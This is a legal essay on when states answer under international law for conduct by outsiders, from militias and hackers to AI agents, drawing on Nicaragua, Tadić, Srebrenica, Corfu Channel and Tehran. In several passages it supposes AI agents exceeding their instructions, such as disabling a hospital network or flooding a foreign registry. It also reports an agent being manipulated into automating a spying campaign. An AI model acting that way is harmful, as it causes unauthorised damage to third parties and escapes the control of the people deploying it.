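Instructions are the simplest case. A government recruits people to supplement its own forces, or sends "volunteers" into a neighbouring country, and tells them what to do. Their work need not be governmental. Direction and control cover cases where the state was running the operation but no one can point to an order for the particular act. The Commission does not explain how direction differs from control in its commentary on this article.

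Whichever link the claimant chooses, it must connect the state to the wrongful conduct itself. This is the main reason general support counts for so little. Suppose a defence ministry pays a private security firm, picks its director and tells it to guard an embassy. If the guards kidnap a journalist across the city, the ministry has influence over the firm, but none of it concerns the kidnapping.

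For direction and control, paragraph 3 of the commentary requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the wrongful conduct was "an integral part of that operation". The Commission excludes conduct that was only incidental or peripheral to the operation and escaped the state's direction or control. If the ministry's own officers lead the guards on a raid and a guard injures a bystander while forcing a door, the injury is probably an integral part of the raid. If he slips away afterwards to rob a shop, the robbery is peripheral to the raid and nobody is controlling him.

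### When outsiders ignore their instructions

Paragraph 8 of the Commission's commentary covers cases where outsiders acting for a state go beyond what it authorised, so it is the closest text to the problem of AI agents that exceed their instructions. The paragraph cites no judgment, so its interpretation depends on its wording. A state that only gives lawful instructions does not bear the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully, but a state with effective control over the outsiders is responsible even if they ignored particular instructions.

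These two sentences are hard to reconcile at first. Control has to relate to the wrongful conduct itself, and a man who does what the state has just forbidden seems, at that moment, to be outside its control.

The answer is probably that controlling an operation is different from securing obedience to every order. A ministry might hire a firm to board a ship in a foreign port, on a lawful mission, and forbid the use of force. In one version, it sends written instructions and waits for a report. In another, a naval officer watches through the boarders' cameras, talks to them by radio, and decides when they go in and when they leave. In both versions, a boarder beats a sailor. In the first, the ministry's only connection with the beating is its written instructions, which did not call for it. In the second, the officer was running the operation in which the beating took place, and the boarder's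 disobedience does not change that. On this reading, the sentences are consistent because they describe different relationships.

This reading has a limit, because disobedience is also evidence of a lack of control. If the boarders ignored everything the officer said, she would not be controlling them. The Commission refers only to "particular instructions", which suggests isolated lapses in an operation that otherwise does what the state wants, but it does not say how many lapses would rule out control.

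The judgment in the Bosnian case raises a more serious doubt. In explaining the purpose of Article 8, the International Court of Justice asked whether state organs had "originated the genocide" through their instructions, direction or control. A judge who took that wording literally might refuse to attribute the second beating, since the officer did not originate it and had forbidden it. However, the Court was not dealing with disobedience, and elsewhere in the judgment it asked only whether the state had effective control over the action during which the wrong was committed. The officer would meet that test. The Commission's sentence is a plausible interpretation of the test, but the Court did not have to apply it to a disobeyed order in either judgment.

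When a state gave instructions and then stepped back, the International Law Commission asks whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. "Incidental" is an unfortunate word here because the Commission uses it in conflicting ways. In paragraph 3 of its commentary, conduct only incidentally associated with an operation may be excluded, while in paragraph 8, conduct really incidental to the mission counts against the state. The word probably means something like "by chance" in paragraph 3, whereas in paragraph 8 it seems to mean "naturally going with", as when lawyers speak of powers incidental to an office.

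Even so, it is unclear which acts are incidental to a mission. On a narrow reading, the state answers only for what the task practically required. If a ministry sends an investigator to fetch papers from a locked room, he has to open the lock somehow, so breaking it is incidental. If he bribed a clerk for papers he could have asked for, the bribe is not incidental. On a broad reading, anything he did to complete the task is incidental, including the bribe, and only acts for his own purposes go beyond it.

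Each reading has some support in the text. The state answers unless the conduct "clearly" went beyond the mission, which favours the broad reading. But the broad reading gives very little effect to the statement that a state does not assume the risk that its instructions will be carried out unlawfully, since most people who carry out a task unlawfully are still trying to carry it out.

The choice matters a great deal for AI agents, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is often pursuing the goal it was given by means that nobody wanted. If a contractor had caused the flood of searches in the customs example, the ministry would answer for it only on the broad reading, under which the flood is incidental to the mission. The flood is not incidental on the narrow reading, because slower searches would have found the same records. The hijacked agent that serves a smuggler falls outside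 the mission on both readings.

### A state, its hackers and an AI agent

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that attackers had made heavy use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, in a spying operation. The agent automated 80–90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025). The operation targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

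The campaign is relevant here because it involves a chain of two links, from a state to a group of hackers and from the hackers to an agent. It is not a clear case of an agent exceeding its deployer's instructions. The attackers manipulated Claude into doing what its developer did not want, but it mostly did what the attackers wanted.

"State-sponsored" is a security industry term that does not establish whether a state is legally responsible. If the hackers were officers of an intelligence service, they were a state organ, and the state would answer for what they did in that capacity without any test of control. If they were contractors who received a list of targets from a ministry, their attacks on those targets would be attributable to the state as conduct on its instructions. But a sponsor may only provide money, tools and a safe place to work. The United States did more than that for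 the contras, and it was not enough to make their conduct attributable to the United States. Anthropic's confidence about who was behind the campaign, however well founded, does not show which of these relationships existed.

The link between the hackers and the agent raises a different problem, because Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons" and lawyers disagree about whether a machine can be treated as an actor at all. On the simplest view, the agent was the hackers' tool and everything it did was their conduct, so the state's responsibility depends entirely on its relationship with the hackers. If one applies the control test to the agent by analogy, the result depends on what the people in the chain decided.

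The figure of 80–90% matters much less for that purpose than it may seem to. In the attacks on the Nicaraguan ports, hired men carried out the raids while Americans planned, directed and supported them, and the International Court of Justice attributed the attacks to the United States. The legal test is who controlled the operation, and a commander may control it without doing any of the work. A few human decisions could be enough if they settled which organisation to attack, whether to break in and what to take, but not if they concerned only the timing and the budget.

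If a ministry chose the targets and its own officials made each of those decisions, it would have controlled the intrusions they approved. That would include the many small steps the agent chose between approvals, as long as those steps were an integral part of the intrusion. If the ministry only supplied the list of targets and the hackers made the decisions, it would have given instructions but lacked effective control. It would then be responsible for attacks on the listed organisations, while the risk of anything further would fall mainly on the hackers. Whether the spying breached an international obligation would be a separate question.

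Suppose the agent exceeds its instructions. Between two approvals, it finds a connection from a chemical company to a hospital, enters the hospital's network and disables it. Nobody chose the hospital or knew about it. If the ministry's officials were running the intrusion, the claimant could argue that the attack on the hospital was part of an operation they controlled, even if they had told the agent to stay within the company. The ministry would reply that the agent was no longer under their control once it left the approved target. If the ministry had only supplied the list, it would be responsible for the attack on the hospital only if entering the hospital's network was incidental to spying on the chemical company. That seems doubtful on either reading, unless the agent went there to look for the company's data.

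Evidence of control might be easier to find now than in the 1980s, when the Court had to piece together the American role from press reports, official documents and the testimony of people such as Chamorro, some of whose account it considered probably hearsay. An AI agent can leave a record of each step and approval, and a company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see it. Hackers who run a downloadable model on their own machines would keep the record to themselves, and a claimant would have to prove control without it.

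## Tadić: the overall-control test

The overall-control test, the looser test that the International Court of Justice rejected in the Srebrenica case, came from the trial of Duško Tadić at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* reports that in 1992 Bosnian Serb forces took over the district of Prijedor and attacked the town of Kozarac, and that non-Serb civilians were held in several prison facilities. Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was accused of crimes against those civilians. IWPR's *Tadic Case* (1999), a news report of the time, noted that he was the first person since Nuremberg to stand trial for war crimes before an international criminal court. The ICTY tried individuals and had no power to hold a state responsible, but some of the charges depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting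 on behalf of Yugoslavia. The test the tribunal used to decide this became the main alternative to effective control.

### Why a criminal court needed a rule of attribution

These charges were for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties that protect prisoners and civilians in war. In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (1999) explained that grave breaches can occur only in an international armed conflict. The judges accepted that the war in Bosnia had been international until 19 May 1992, when the Yugoslav army formally withdrew. The attack on Kozarac came five days later. By then the war looked like an internal one between the Bosnian government and the Bosnian Serbs, and a majority of the trial judges acquitted Tadić of the grave breaches.

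A war inside one country becomes international if another state sends in troops, or if some of the fighters act on another state's behalf. The Appeals Chamber therefore had to decide when an armed group acts for a foreign state. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, requires irregular fighters to belong to a party to the conflict, and the judges inferred that the party must have some control over them. They found nothing in the law of war about how much control was needed, so they turned to the law of state responsibility.

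The prosecution had argued that rules about states had no bearing on an individual's guilt, and that a "demonstrable link" between the group and the state should be enough. The judges replied that deciding whether a state is responsible and deciding whether a war is international both raise the same preliminary question of when a person who is not an official acts for a state. If he does, the state may have to answer for his act, and the war is international. The judges said the conditions for acting for a state must logically be the same in both cases. Much of the later criticism targets this step.

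### More than money and weapons

The trial majority had applied the effective-control test from *Nicaragua* and found no evidence that Belgrade directed the Bosnian Serb army's operations. The Appeals Chamber held that this was the wrong test for an organised armed group. In paragraph 145 it required "overall control going beyond the mere financing and equipping of such forces", together with "participation in the planning and supervision of military operations". The state does not have to order particular acts, plan every operation or choose the targets.

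Money, weapons and training are not enough by themselves to establish overall control. The judges based this partly on how governments had treated national liberation movements such as the Palestine Liberation Organization and South Africa's African National Congress. Some states gave these movements bases, funds and military help, but even the governments the movements were fighting did not hold those states responsible for what the movements did.

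The wording of the test varies within the judgment. Paragraph 131 refers to coordinating a group's military activity or helping with its general planning, while paragraph 145 refers to both planning and supervision. A state that helps plan a campaign without supervising it would satisfy paragraph 131 but perhaps not paragraph 145. The judges also wanted stronger evidence when the fighting takes place outside the sponsor's territory, although they thought control might be easier to establish if the sponsor is a neighbour that wants some of the territory where the fighting occurs.

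There was a good deal of evidence that Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb army. When the Yugoslav army withdrew from Bosnia, it left behind its Bosnian Serb soldiers and their equipment. The new army had largely the same commanders, ranks and suppliers, and Yugoslavia kept paying its officers. Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, who dissented at the trial, called the creation of this army "a legal fiction".

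The trial majority had seen Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb army as allies coordinating their efforts, and had remarked that Belgrade hardly needed to control an army that shared its aims. The Appeals Chamber reasoned instead that when two forces share aims, the absence of orders between them proves little. The judges also believed that Belgrade had arranged the separation to hide its role, and feared that taking such arrangements at face value would encourage other sponsors to copy them. They held that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992, found that the conventions protected the victims, and convicted Tadić on the six grave-breach counts.

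In August 1994 Belgrade appeared to cut off its support over misgivings about the Bosnian Serb leaders, who soon had little choice but to give way. The Appeals Chamber took this as some confirmation of how much control Belgrade had. The International Court of Justice later treated disagreement between the same parties as a sign of independence, but it was applying the test of complete dependence. The two views are compatible, because a group can be independent enough to defy its sponsor and still too weak to keep doing so. Of the two tests, only overall control allows for such a relationship.

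### Organised groups, individuals and loose bands

The Appeals Chamber kept the stricter approach for individuals and for groups without military organisation. If a state engages a man to blow up a power station abroad, a claimant must show that the state gave him specific instructions for that act or publicly approved it afterwards. General authority over him is not enough. Among other precedents, the judges cited the sabotage cases of 1916, in which individuals set fire to a terminal in New York harbour at the request of the German authorities.

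The judges considered an organised group different because it has a structure, a chain of command, rules and outward symbols of authority. Its members normally follow its standards and obey its head. A state that controls the leadership can therefore direct the fighters through it, whereas a state that stirs up a crowd has no leader through whom to restrain it. The judges had armies and rebel bands in mind, and it is uncertain how far their reasoning would apply to a set of AI agents working under one program.

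The Appeals Chamber also described a third way to attribute a person's acts to a state, which applies when the person behaves as part of the state's apparatus although no law has made them an official. A Dutchman named Menten wore a German uniform and served as an interpreter with a unit that killed civilians in Poland. The Dutch courts treated him as a functionary of the enemy, and the Appeals Chamber thought such a person's acts were the state's, whatever instructions he had.

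An example in paragraph 119 attracts less attention than the overall-control test but may matter more for AI agents. A state asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and he seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The Appeals Chamber thought the state would be responsible because it had asked him to do the job, by analogy with the ultra vires rule. The case of the armed miners who fire on the Americans they were supposed to protect is almost identical. On the Chamber's view, Mexico would answer for the shooting even if it had no control over the miners' operation.

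Two years later the International Law Commission declined to place that risk on a state that gives lawful instructions. The tribunal cited no decision for its example, which is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph of its judgment, where it required specific instructions. If the example is right, a state could rarely escape responsibility for an outsider who acts wrongly while performing a lawful task. Most deployers give their agents lawful tasks.

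### A group that disobeys

The Appeals Chamber argues in paragraphs 120 to 123 that a state should answer for acts it did not order, or even forbade. It extends the logic of the ultra vires rule for state organs to organised groups under a state's overall control. Such a group carries out a series of activities, and the state will not have ordered each one separately. If a claimant had to prove an order for every act, a state could leave the worst parts of a war to a militia and then deny responsibility because it gave no instructions. The judges concluded that such control "to some extent equates the group with State organs proper", and that the reasoning in Youmans should largely apply to these groups too.

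They acknowledged that an officer's acts are attributed to the state because of his legal status, while a militia's acts are attributed to it because the state controls the militia. This weakens the analogy, because a militia's disobedience may be evidence that the state has lost control of it.

The best answer is that the state controls the group as a whole, so one forbidden act doesn't end that control. This works well if a single unit ignores an order that the militia's commanders had accepted. It works less well if the commanders themselves defy the state, and if they do so regularly, the state may no longer have overall control. The judgment is also unclear about purely private crimes. It covers "any misconduct of the group" and the acts of its members, but a fighter who robs a shop for his own benefit seems to represent the state no more than an off-duty constable does.

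### The dispute between the two courts

Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of the five appeal judges, agreed that the war was international but doubted that the new test was necessary and reserved his position on it. He saw the issue as whether Yugoslavia was using force against Bosnia through the Bosnian Serb army. Whether Yugoslavia was also responsible for that army's crimes was a separate question, because a state can use force without breaking the laws of war. He thought *Nicaragua* already supported this distinction, since the International Court of Justice had held that the United States used force by arming and training the contras but did not attribute their abuses to it. He also suggested considering a middle course, in which a state that decides to fight through others must take reasonable care that they do not commit such abuses.

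The International Law Commission made a similar criticism in its 2001 commentary, saying that the tribunal was concerned with individual criminal responsibility and that the question in Tadić was which rules of humanitarian law applied. In 2007 the International Court of Justice added that the tribunal had not needed to decide a general question of state responsibility, which was outside its special field. The Court said that the two questions did not logically require the same test, because a state might be involved deeply enough to make a war international without being responsible for each crime committed in it. On substance, the Court objected that overall control goes beyond the instructions, direction and control listed in Article 8, and so stretches the link between a state and the conduct too far.

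Cassese (2007), a judge who had sat on the Tadić appeal, soon replied in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He pointed out that international courts often have to settle questions outside their own field to decide a case within it. The tribunal had openly relied on the law of state responsibility. He argued that a critic had to show that states and courts had in fact answered the two questions differently, not just that the answers might differ.

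Cassese's strongest argument is that the effective-control test has little support as a rule of customary law. The International Court of Justice cited no state practice for the test in *Nicaragua* in 1986. The International Law Commission then relied on that judgment, and in 2007 the Court relied on both the Commission and its own 1986 judgment.

But the precedents for overall control are not much better. The tribunal relied mainly on four:

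| Case | Who acted | Why it is a doubtful precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stephens | An irregular auxiliary of the Mexican army | He was serving his own state's army |
| Yeager | Revolutionary guards who expelled Americans from Iran in 1979 | They were doing police work that the official forces could no longer do, which is a separate ground of attribution |
| Loizidou | The authorities of northern Cyprus | The court looked at Turkey's control of the territory |
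| Jorgić | Bosnian Serb forces | A German criminal court was deciding whether the war was international |

Marko Milanović had already argued in 2006 that these cases did not support the test. Cassese answered that the claims tribunal in Yeager had in substance found that Iran controlled the guards, without asking for proof of specific instructions. He conceded that in Loizidou the court had inferred Turkey's control over the local authorities from its control over the area. A closer precedent is a UN working group's decision in 2000 about Khiam prison in southern Lebanon. A local militia ran the prison, and Israel helped to finance and train the militia and coordinated operations with it. The working group, which was not a court, applied the overall-control test and concluded that the militia acted on behalf of Israel's army.

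If the evidence is weak on both sides, the narrower test has a slight advantage, because conduct is not attributed by default and whoever proposes the wider rule has to justify it.

Cassese is more persuasive about the consequences. A state that sponsors a secret terrorist group is unlikely to leave a record of its orders, so a claimant who must prove control of each attack will usually fail. The overall-control test lets the claimant prove the state's general relationship with the group instead. Cassese also mentions the Janjaweed militias in Darfur, which Sudan's government armed and financed while denying that it backed them. Bedjaoui had given a similar reason for the ultra vires rule. It is at least as strong for militias, since a state may choose to act through a militia because the connection is hard to prove.

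In his dissent in the Srebrenica case, Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh proposed a narrower use of the test (International Court of Justice, 2007). He thought overall control more appropriate when the state and the group share the objective of committing the crimes. This would have helped Bosnia if it could prove such an objective. It would not help the victims of a militia that did what its sponsor had forbidden, because the sponsor and the militia would have had different aims.

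### Where the test stands

Nineteen years after the Srebrenica judgment, effective control is still the prevailing test for state responsibility, and overall control is used mainly to classify wars. The International Court of Justice did not rule out that use in its 2007 judgment. The International Criminal Court used the test for that purpose in its first trial, which ended in 2012 with the conviction of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. In 2022 a Dutch court used it in the trial over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, and found that the war in eastern Ukraine was international because Russia had overall control of the Donetsk separatists.

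Under this division of labour, a militiaman can be guilty of a grave breach because he was fighting on behalf of a foreign state, even though that state is not responsible for what he did. This odd result is hard to explain to a victim, although Shahabuddeen's distinction makes it coherent.

Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, gives reasons to be wary of avoiding the result by treating overall control as a special rule of attribution for armed conflict. He finds that special rules are rare and always controversial, and asks why there should be one for terrorism, for example, but not for genocide. He thinks varying the rules of attribution from one subject to another requires a very good reason, because they help to hold international law together.

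The European Court of Human Rights takes a different approach. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state owes duties to everyone within its jurisdiction, which can include people abroad if the state controls the area where they live. In Loizidou in 1996, the court held that Turkey was responsible for the policies and actions of the local authorities in northern Cyprus because it had "effective overall control" of the area. The court did not need to decide whether Turkey controlled those policies and actions in detail.

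The American Society of International Law reported that the European Court of Human Rights, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (9 July 2025), unanimously found that Russia had exercised effective control over the self-proclaimed republics of Donetsk and Luhansk. An earlier decision on whether the case could proceed had dated Russia's control of parts of eastern Ukraine from 11 May 2014, according to Global Rights Compliance's *ECtHR Issues its Judgment in the Inter-State Case* (2025).

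Here, unlike in *Nicaragua*, "effective control" means a state's control over territory and the people there, and a claimant does not have to connect that control to a particular operation. Strasbourg Observers (2025) discusses it as a question of jurisdiction and describes the judgment as a watershed for the convention's application to the conduct of hostilities. In an earlier case between Georgia and Russia, the court had held that a state could not have effective control during the active phase of fighting.

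Lawyers disagree about how far such rulings bear on attribution. Milanović had argued that Loizidou and the cases that followed it concerned only jurisdiction. Cassese thought that when a court decides which state had jurisdiction over a victim, it also decides which state is responsible for the violation. Balcerzak (2025), in *The War in Ukraine Before the European Court of Human Rights*, lists attribution among the areas where the 2025 judgment was innovative. Still, a finding that Russia controlled the territory does not endorse Tadić, which concerns control over an armed group wherever it fights. The practical result can be similar, because in both cases a claimant may succeed without proving that the state controlled the particular act.

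### The militia and the hospital

Suppose a state pays and trains a militia in a neighbouring country and supplies its mortars. The state's officers help the militia's commanders plan a campaign to capture a valley, and review progress every week. They leave each attack to the commanders but give one firm order, not to touch the hospital in the valley's main town. During the attack on the town, a local commander decides the hospital is in his way and shells it, killing patients. We assume that the shelling breaks the laws of war.

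Under the overall-control test, the shelling is the state's act. The militia is an organised group with commanders, and the state did more than pay and equip it, because the state's officers helped plan the campaign and supervised it. The order about the hospital does not affect attribution, just as the mayor's order did not relieve Mexico of responsibility in Youmans.

Under the effective-control test, the state is probably not responsible for the shelling. Its officers helped to plan the campaign, but they did not run the attack on the town, and in *Nicaragua* even a decisive part in planning was not enough. The victims could argue that the shelling was incidental to a mission the state had ordered, but the express prohibition makes that argument difficult. The state could still owe compensation for its own officials' conduct, such as supplying the mortars when they knew how the militia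 behaved.

Small changes to the facts bring the two tests back into agreement:

| What the state did | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, armed and trained the militia and told it to capture the valley, but took no part in planning or supervision | Probably not attributable | Probably not attributable |
| Also helped to plan the campaign and reviewed its progress | Probably not attributable | Attributable |
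| Also had an officer directing the attack on the town by radio | Probably attributable | Attributable |

In the first row, a general aim is probably too little to count as a part in planning. In the last row, the state is responsible on the International Law Commission's view, even though the commander ignored the order, because it controlled the operation in which he did so. The Appeals Chamber would have disagreed about what effective control requires in that case. It read *Nicaragua* as requiring specific instructions to commit the unlawful act, and on that reading a state could never have effective control over something it had forbidden.

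The tests therefore lead to different results when a state helps to run the campaign but not the attack. The order to spare the hospital has little effect on either result. If the officers had never mentioned the hospital, the shelling would still be attributable under overall control, and under effective control the victims would still have to show that the state directed the attack or that the shelling was incidental to its instructions.

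## Corfu Channel and the Tehran embassy: answering for what others did

A claimant who cannot show that a state controlled the people who did the harm may still have a case against it if the state's officials knew of the danger and did nothing, or if they approved of the harm afterwards and kept it going. The leading cases concern British warships that hit mines off the Albanian coast in 1946 and militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

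### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Corfu and Albania. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the Volage struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and found no mines when it checked in early 1945. Three weeks after the explosions it swept again and cut 22 moored mines that somebody had recently laid.

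Britain never fully dropped the allegation that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers a few days before the explosions. The judges required more certainty for so grave a charge, and they never established who laid the mines. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them.

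The judges held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control does affect how a claimant may prove its case. Britain could not investigate on the Albanian coast, so the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania could not simply reply that it knew nothing, because a state may have to explain, up to a point, how it has used the means it had of finding out.

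Some of the evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. Albania watched the strait closely. A coastal battery had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and in the days before the explosions lookouts had orders to report every movement. When the British swept the channel in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the ships but not about the minefield in its waters, and it opened no inquiry.

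The judges also considered whether a lookout would have noticed the minelayers. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's experts ran a test with a blacked-out motor vessel off one of the lookout posts. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the vessel at 570. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

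Albania therefore had to announce the minefield to shipping and warn the approaching warships. The judges based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. They allowed that the mines might have been laid only the night before, too late for a general notice. But there was still time to warn the British ships directly, because a lookout reported them at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion.

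The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths, not only for failing to warn the ships. Britain claimed £875,000, and the judges left the amount to later proceedings. It helped Britain's case that Albania had only needed to give a warning, which would very probably have kept the ships out of the minefield.

### The embassy in Tehran

On 4 November 1979 armed militants attacked the American embassy in Tehran, overran it in about three hours and took the staff hostage. No police officer, soldier or official tried to stop the attack. The next day militants attacked the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz.

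The International Court of Justice (1980) treated the attack and the months that followed as separate phases. The militants were private persons when they attacked. Nobody suggested that they had official status, and there was too little evidence that a state organ had assigned them the operation. Three days earlier, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's religious leader, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the judges thought this too general to authorise seizing an embassy. He reportedly telephoned his congratulations on the evening of the attack, but that did not make it Iran's act either.

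Iran was nevertheless in breach from the first day, because a host state must take all appropriate steps to protect foreign missions. The judges found that the Iranian authorities knew of this duty, knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act, had the means to do so, and completely failed to act. Iran's response to other incidents showed that it had the means. In February 1979, Revolutionary Guards quickly freed the ambassador from an earlier group of attackers. Police protected the embassy from a large crowd three days before the seizure. When militants entered the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah on 6 November, the authorities promptly removed them.

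Over the next two weeks, the foreign minister announced that the government endorsed and supported the students, and Khomeini forbade officials to meet President Carter's envoys. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy would remain occupied and most of the hostages captive until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. In the Court's view, this official approval and the decision to prolong the situation made the continuing occupation an act of Iran and the militants its agents.

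At first, Iran had failed to protect the embassy from other people. Once the occupation became Iran's own act, Iran was also violating the rules that forbid a host state to enter an embassy or detain a diplomat. The International Court of Justice considered these breaches even more serious and held, by twelve votes to three, that Iran had to make reparation.

### From approval to adoption

Article 11, on conduct that a state adopts as its own, covers the later phase of the Tehran case. The International Law Commission chose the word "adopts" because governments often express general approval of conduct without meaning to answer for it. Iran's case was probably different because it went on holding the hostages for a purpose of its own. A minister who praises a private company's AI agent for exposing a foreign rival's secrets has not adopted the agent's conduct. If the government then has the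 company keep the agent inside the rival's network, and uses that access as a bargaining chip, its position is much closer to Iran's.

It is less clear whether a state that adopts conduct becomes responsible for it from the start. In Tehran the question made no practical difference, because Iran already had to answer for failing to protect the embassy. The Commission sees good reason to give adoption retroactive effect if it is unequivocal and unqualified. It relies on a lighthouse arbitration in which Greece had to answer for a breach of contract that Crete had begun while still an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire. Greece had endorsed and continued the breach.

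Adoption can also establish a state's responsibility when it is unclear whether people were acting for it all along. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and flew him to Israel. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, called them a "volunteer group". They may have been acting on Israel's instructions, but if Israel later adopted the capture, that question does not need to be settled. Adoption could likewise help a claimant who cannot find out whether a ministry was secretly directing a company's agent.

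The conduct must still breach an obligation of the adopting state. An intrusion by a company's agent may break no international rule at first but become a wrongful act once a state adopts it. Article 11 covers conduct that has already begun, whereas the treaty-following AI proposal would have states accept an agent's acts in advance.

### What due diligence requires

Most governments that learn of a harmful private agent will not adopt what it did, so the claim against them will be that they failed to prevent it. The International Law Commission sees in the Tehran case a general pattern in which a state is not responsible for private people's seizure of an embassy, but is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

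In the Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice explained in more detail what such a failure consists of. It held that the killings were not attributable to Serbia, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed or effectively controlled the perpetrators, but it went on to consider whether Serbia had done what it could to prevent them. The Genocide Convention obliges states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, but not to succeed.

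The duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. This is wider than the rule in Corfu Channel, which concerned a danger that Albania knew about. It also differs from complicity, which requires that the state's organs actually knew genocide was about to happen or was under way. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which varies with its distance from the events and the strength of its links with those people. International law also limits what it may do. A state that ignores the risk breaches the duty only if genocide takes place.

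Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state party to the Genocide Convention. On 14 July 1995 the European negotiator Carl Bildt met Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president, and pressed him to get aid workers to the people of Srebrenica. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević told him he had warned General Mladić "not to do this, but he didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this.

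The judges took what Milošević had said to Mladić as evidence that officials in Belgrade knew of the dangers. His words did not help Serbia show that it had tried to prevent them, and the judges found that its organs had done nothing. Similarly, a deployer's instruction that an AI agent stay out of hospital networks shows that somebody foresaw the harm, and it may count against the deployer if nobody then checks what the agent is doing.

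Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. The judges reasoned that this is generally difficult to prove, and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. But the same argument can defeat a claim for compensation, because a state owes compensation only for injury that its breach caused. Britain had not faced this problem with its claim against Albania, but the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent, since it could not conclude that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide.

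In the July 2025 climate opinion, the judges described the care a state must take before any particular emergency arises. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and it must supervise private operators as well as public ones. It must do more when the harm is more probable or more serious, and when it has greater resources. It must also seek scientific information and use readily available technology, and it may not ignore plausible signs of risk because the science is uncertain.

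Non-binding standards can also help determine how much care is enough, which could matter for AI agents because few binding rules cover them. In a post on Just Security, the Partnership on AI recommends testing before and after deployment, systems that detect failures, limits on what an agent can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. If such measures became standard practice, a state that required none of them would find it harder to claim that it had taken enough care.

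### Harm without physical damage

The mines damaged two ships, and the climate opinion concerns harm to the environment. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether a state has a comparable duty when someone uses computers on its territory to freeze a foreign registry or copy its contents without causing physical damage.

The wording of Corfu Channel supports a broad duty, because it refers to acts contrary to the rights of other states and does not mention physical damage. A state can also have rights over information. For example, the duty to protect an embassy extends to its archives, and an intruder who photographs the archives violates them without damaging anything. Just Security cautiously takes the broad view of AI agents, saying that states "arguably" have to exercise care over agents that people develop and deploy on their territory, and to try to prevent harm to foreign companies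 and individuals as well as foreign governments.

Those who favour a narrow duty can point out that a specific treaty protects the archives. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from violating international law. The best-developed duty of prevention comes from environmental cases, starting with a 1941 arbitration about fumes that crossed from Canada into the United States, and it covers only significant harm. The United Nations norms on states' use of information technology are voluntary, and governments would have had less reason to write them if everyone had agreed that a binding duty already covered the subject.

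A similar dispute arose in the climate proceedings. Some participants argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm applied only when damage passed directly from one state to another, and the judges rejected that limit. So the Court is willing to apply an old duty to a new way of causing harm, though the harm in that case was still environmental. The duty probably also covers serious disruption through networks, such as the shutdown of a hospital or a power grid, because the effects resemble those of physical damage. The case for applying it to an agent that only copies files is weaker.

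### A private company's AI agent

Suppose the freight insurer from the customs example runs its agent from servers in its home state. On Monday night, thousands of copies of the agent start flooding the neighbouring state's export registry with searches and do not stop, so the exporters cannot ship. The insurer's government neither instructed nor controlled the insurer. If the duty of due diligence covers this kind of harm, the government's responsibility depends on what it knew and when.

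| What the government knows or does | What it probably has to do | Losses it might have to make good |
|---|---|---|
| Before Monday, it knows only that agents of this kind sometimes overload other systems | Have rules on testing and monitoring, and a way to order a shutdown | Those that such rules would have prevented |
| On Monday night, it knows nothing about this agent | Nothing specific | None, if its rules were adequate |
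| On Tuesday morning, the neighbour reports the flood and identifies the servers | Have the insurer stop the agent, or cut off the servers | Those that continue after a prompt order would have worked |
| On Wednesday, it decides to keep the flood going until the neighbour lowers a tariff | End the flood, which is now its own act under Article 11 | Those from Wednesday on, and perhaps all of them |

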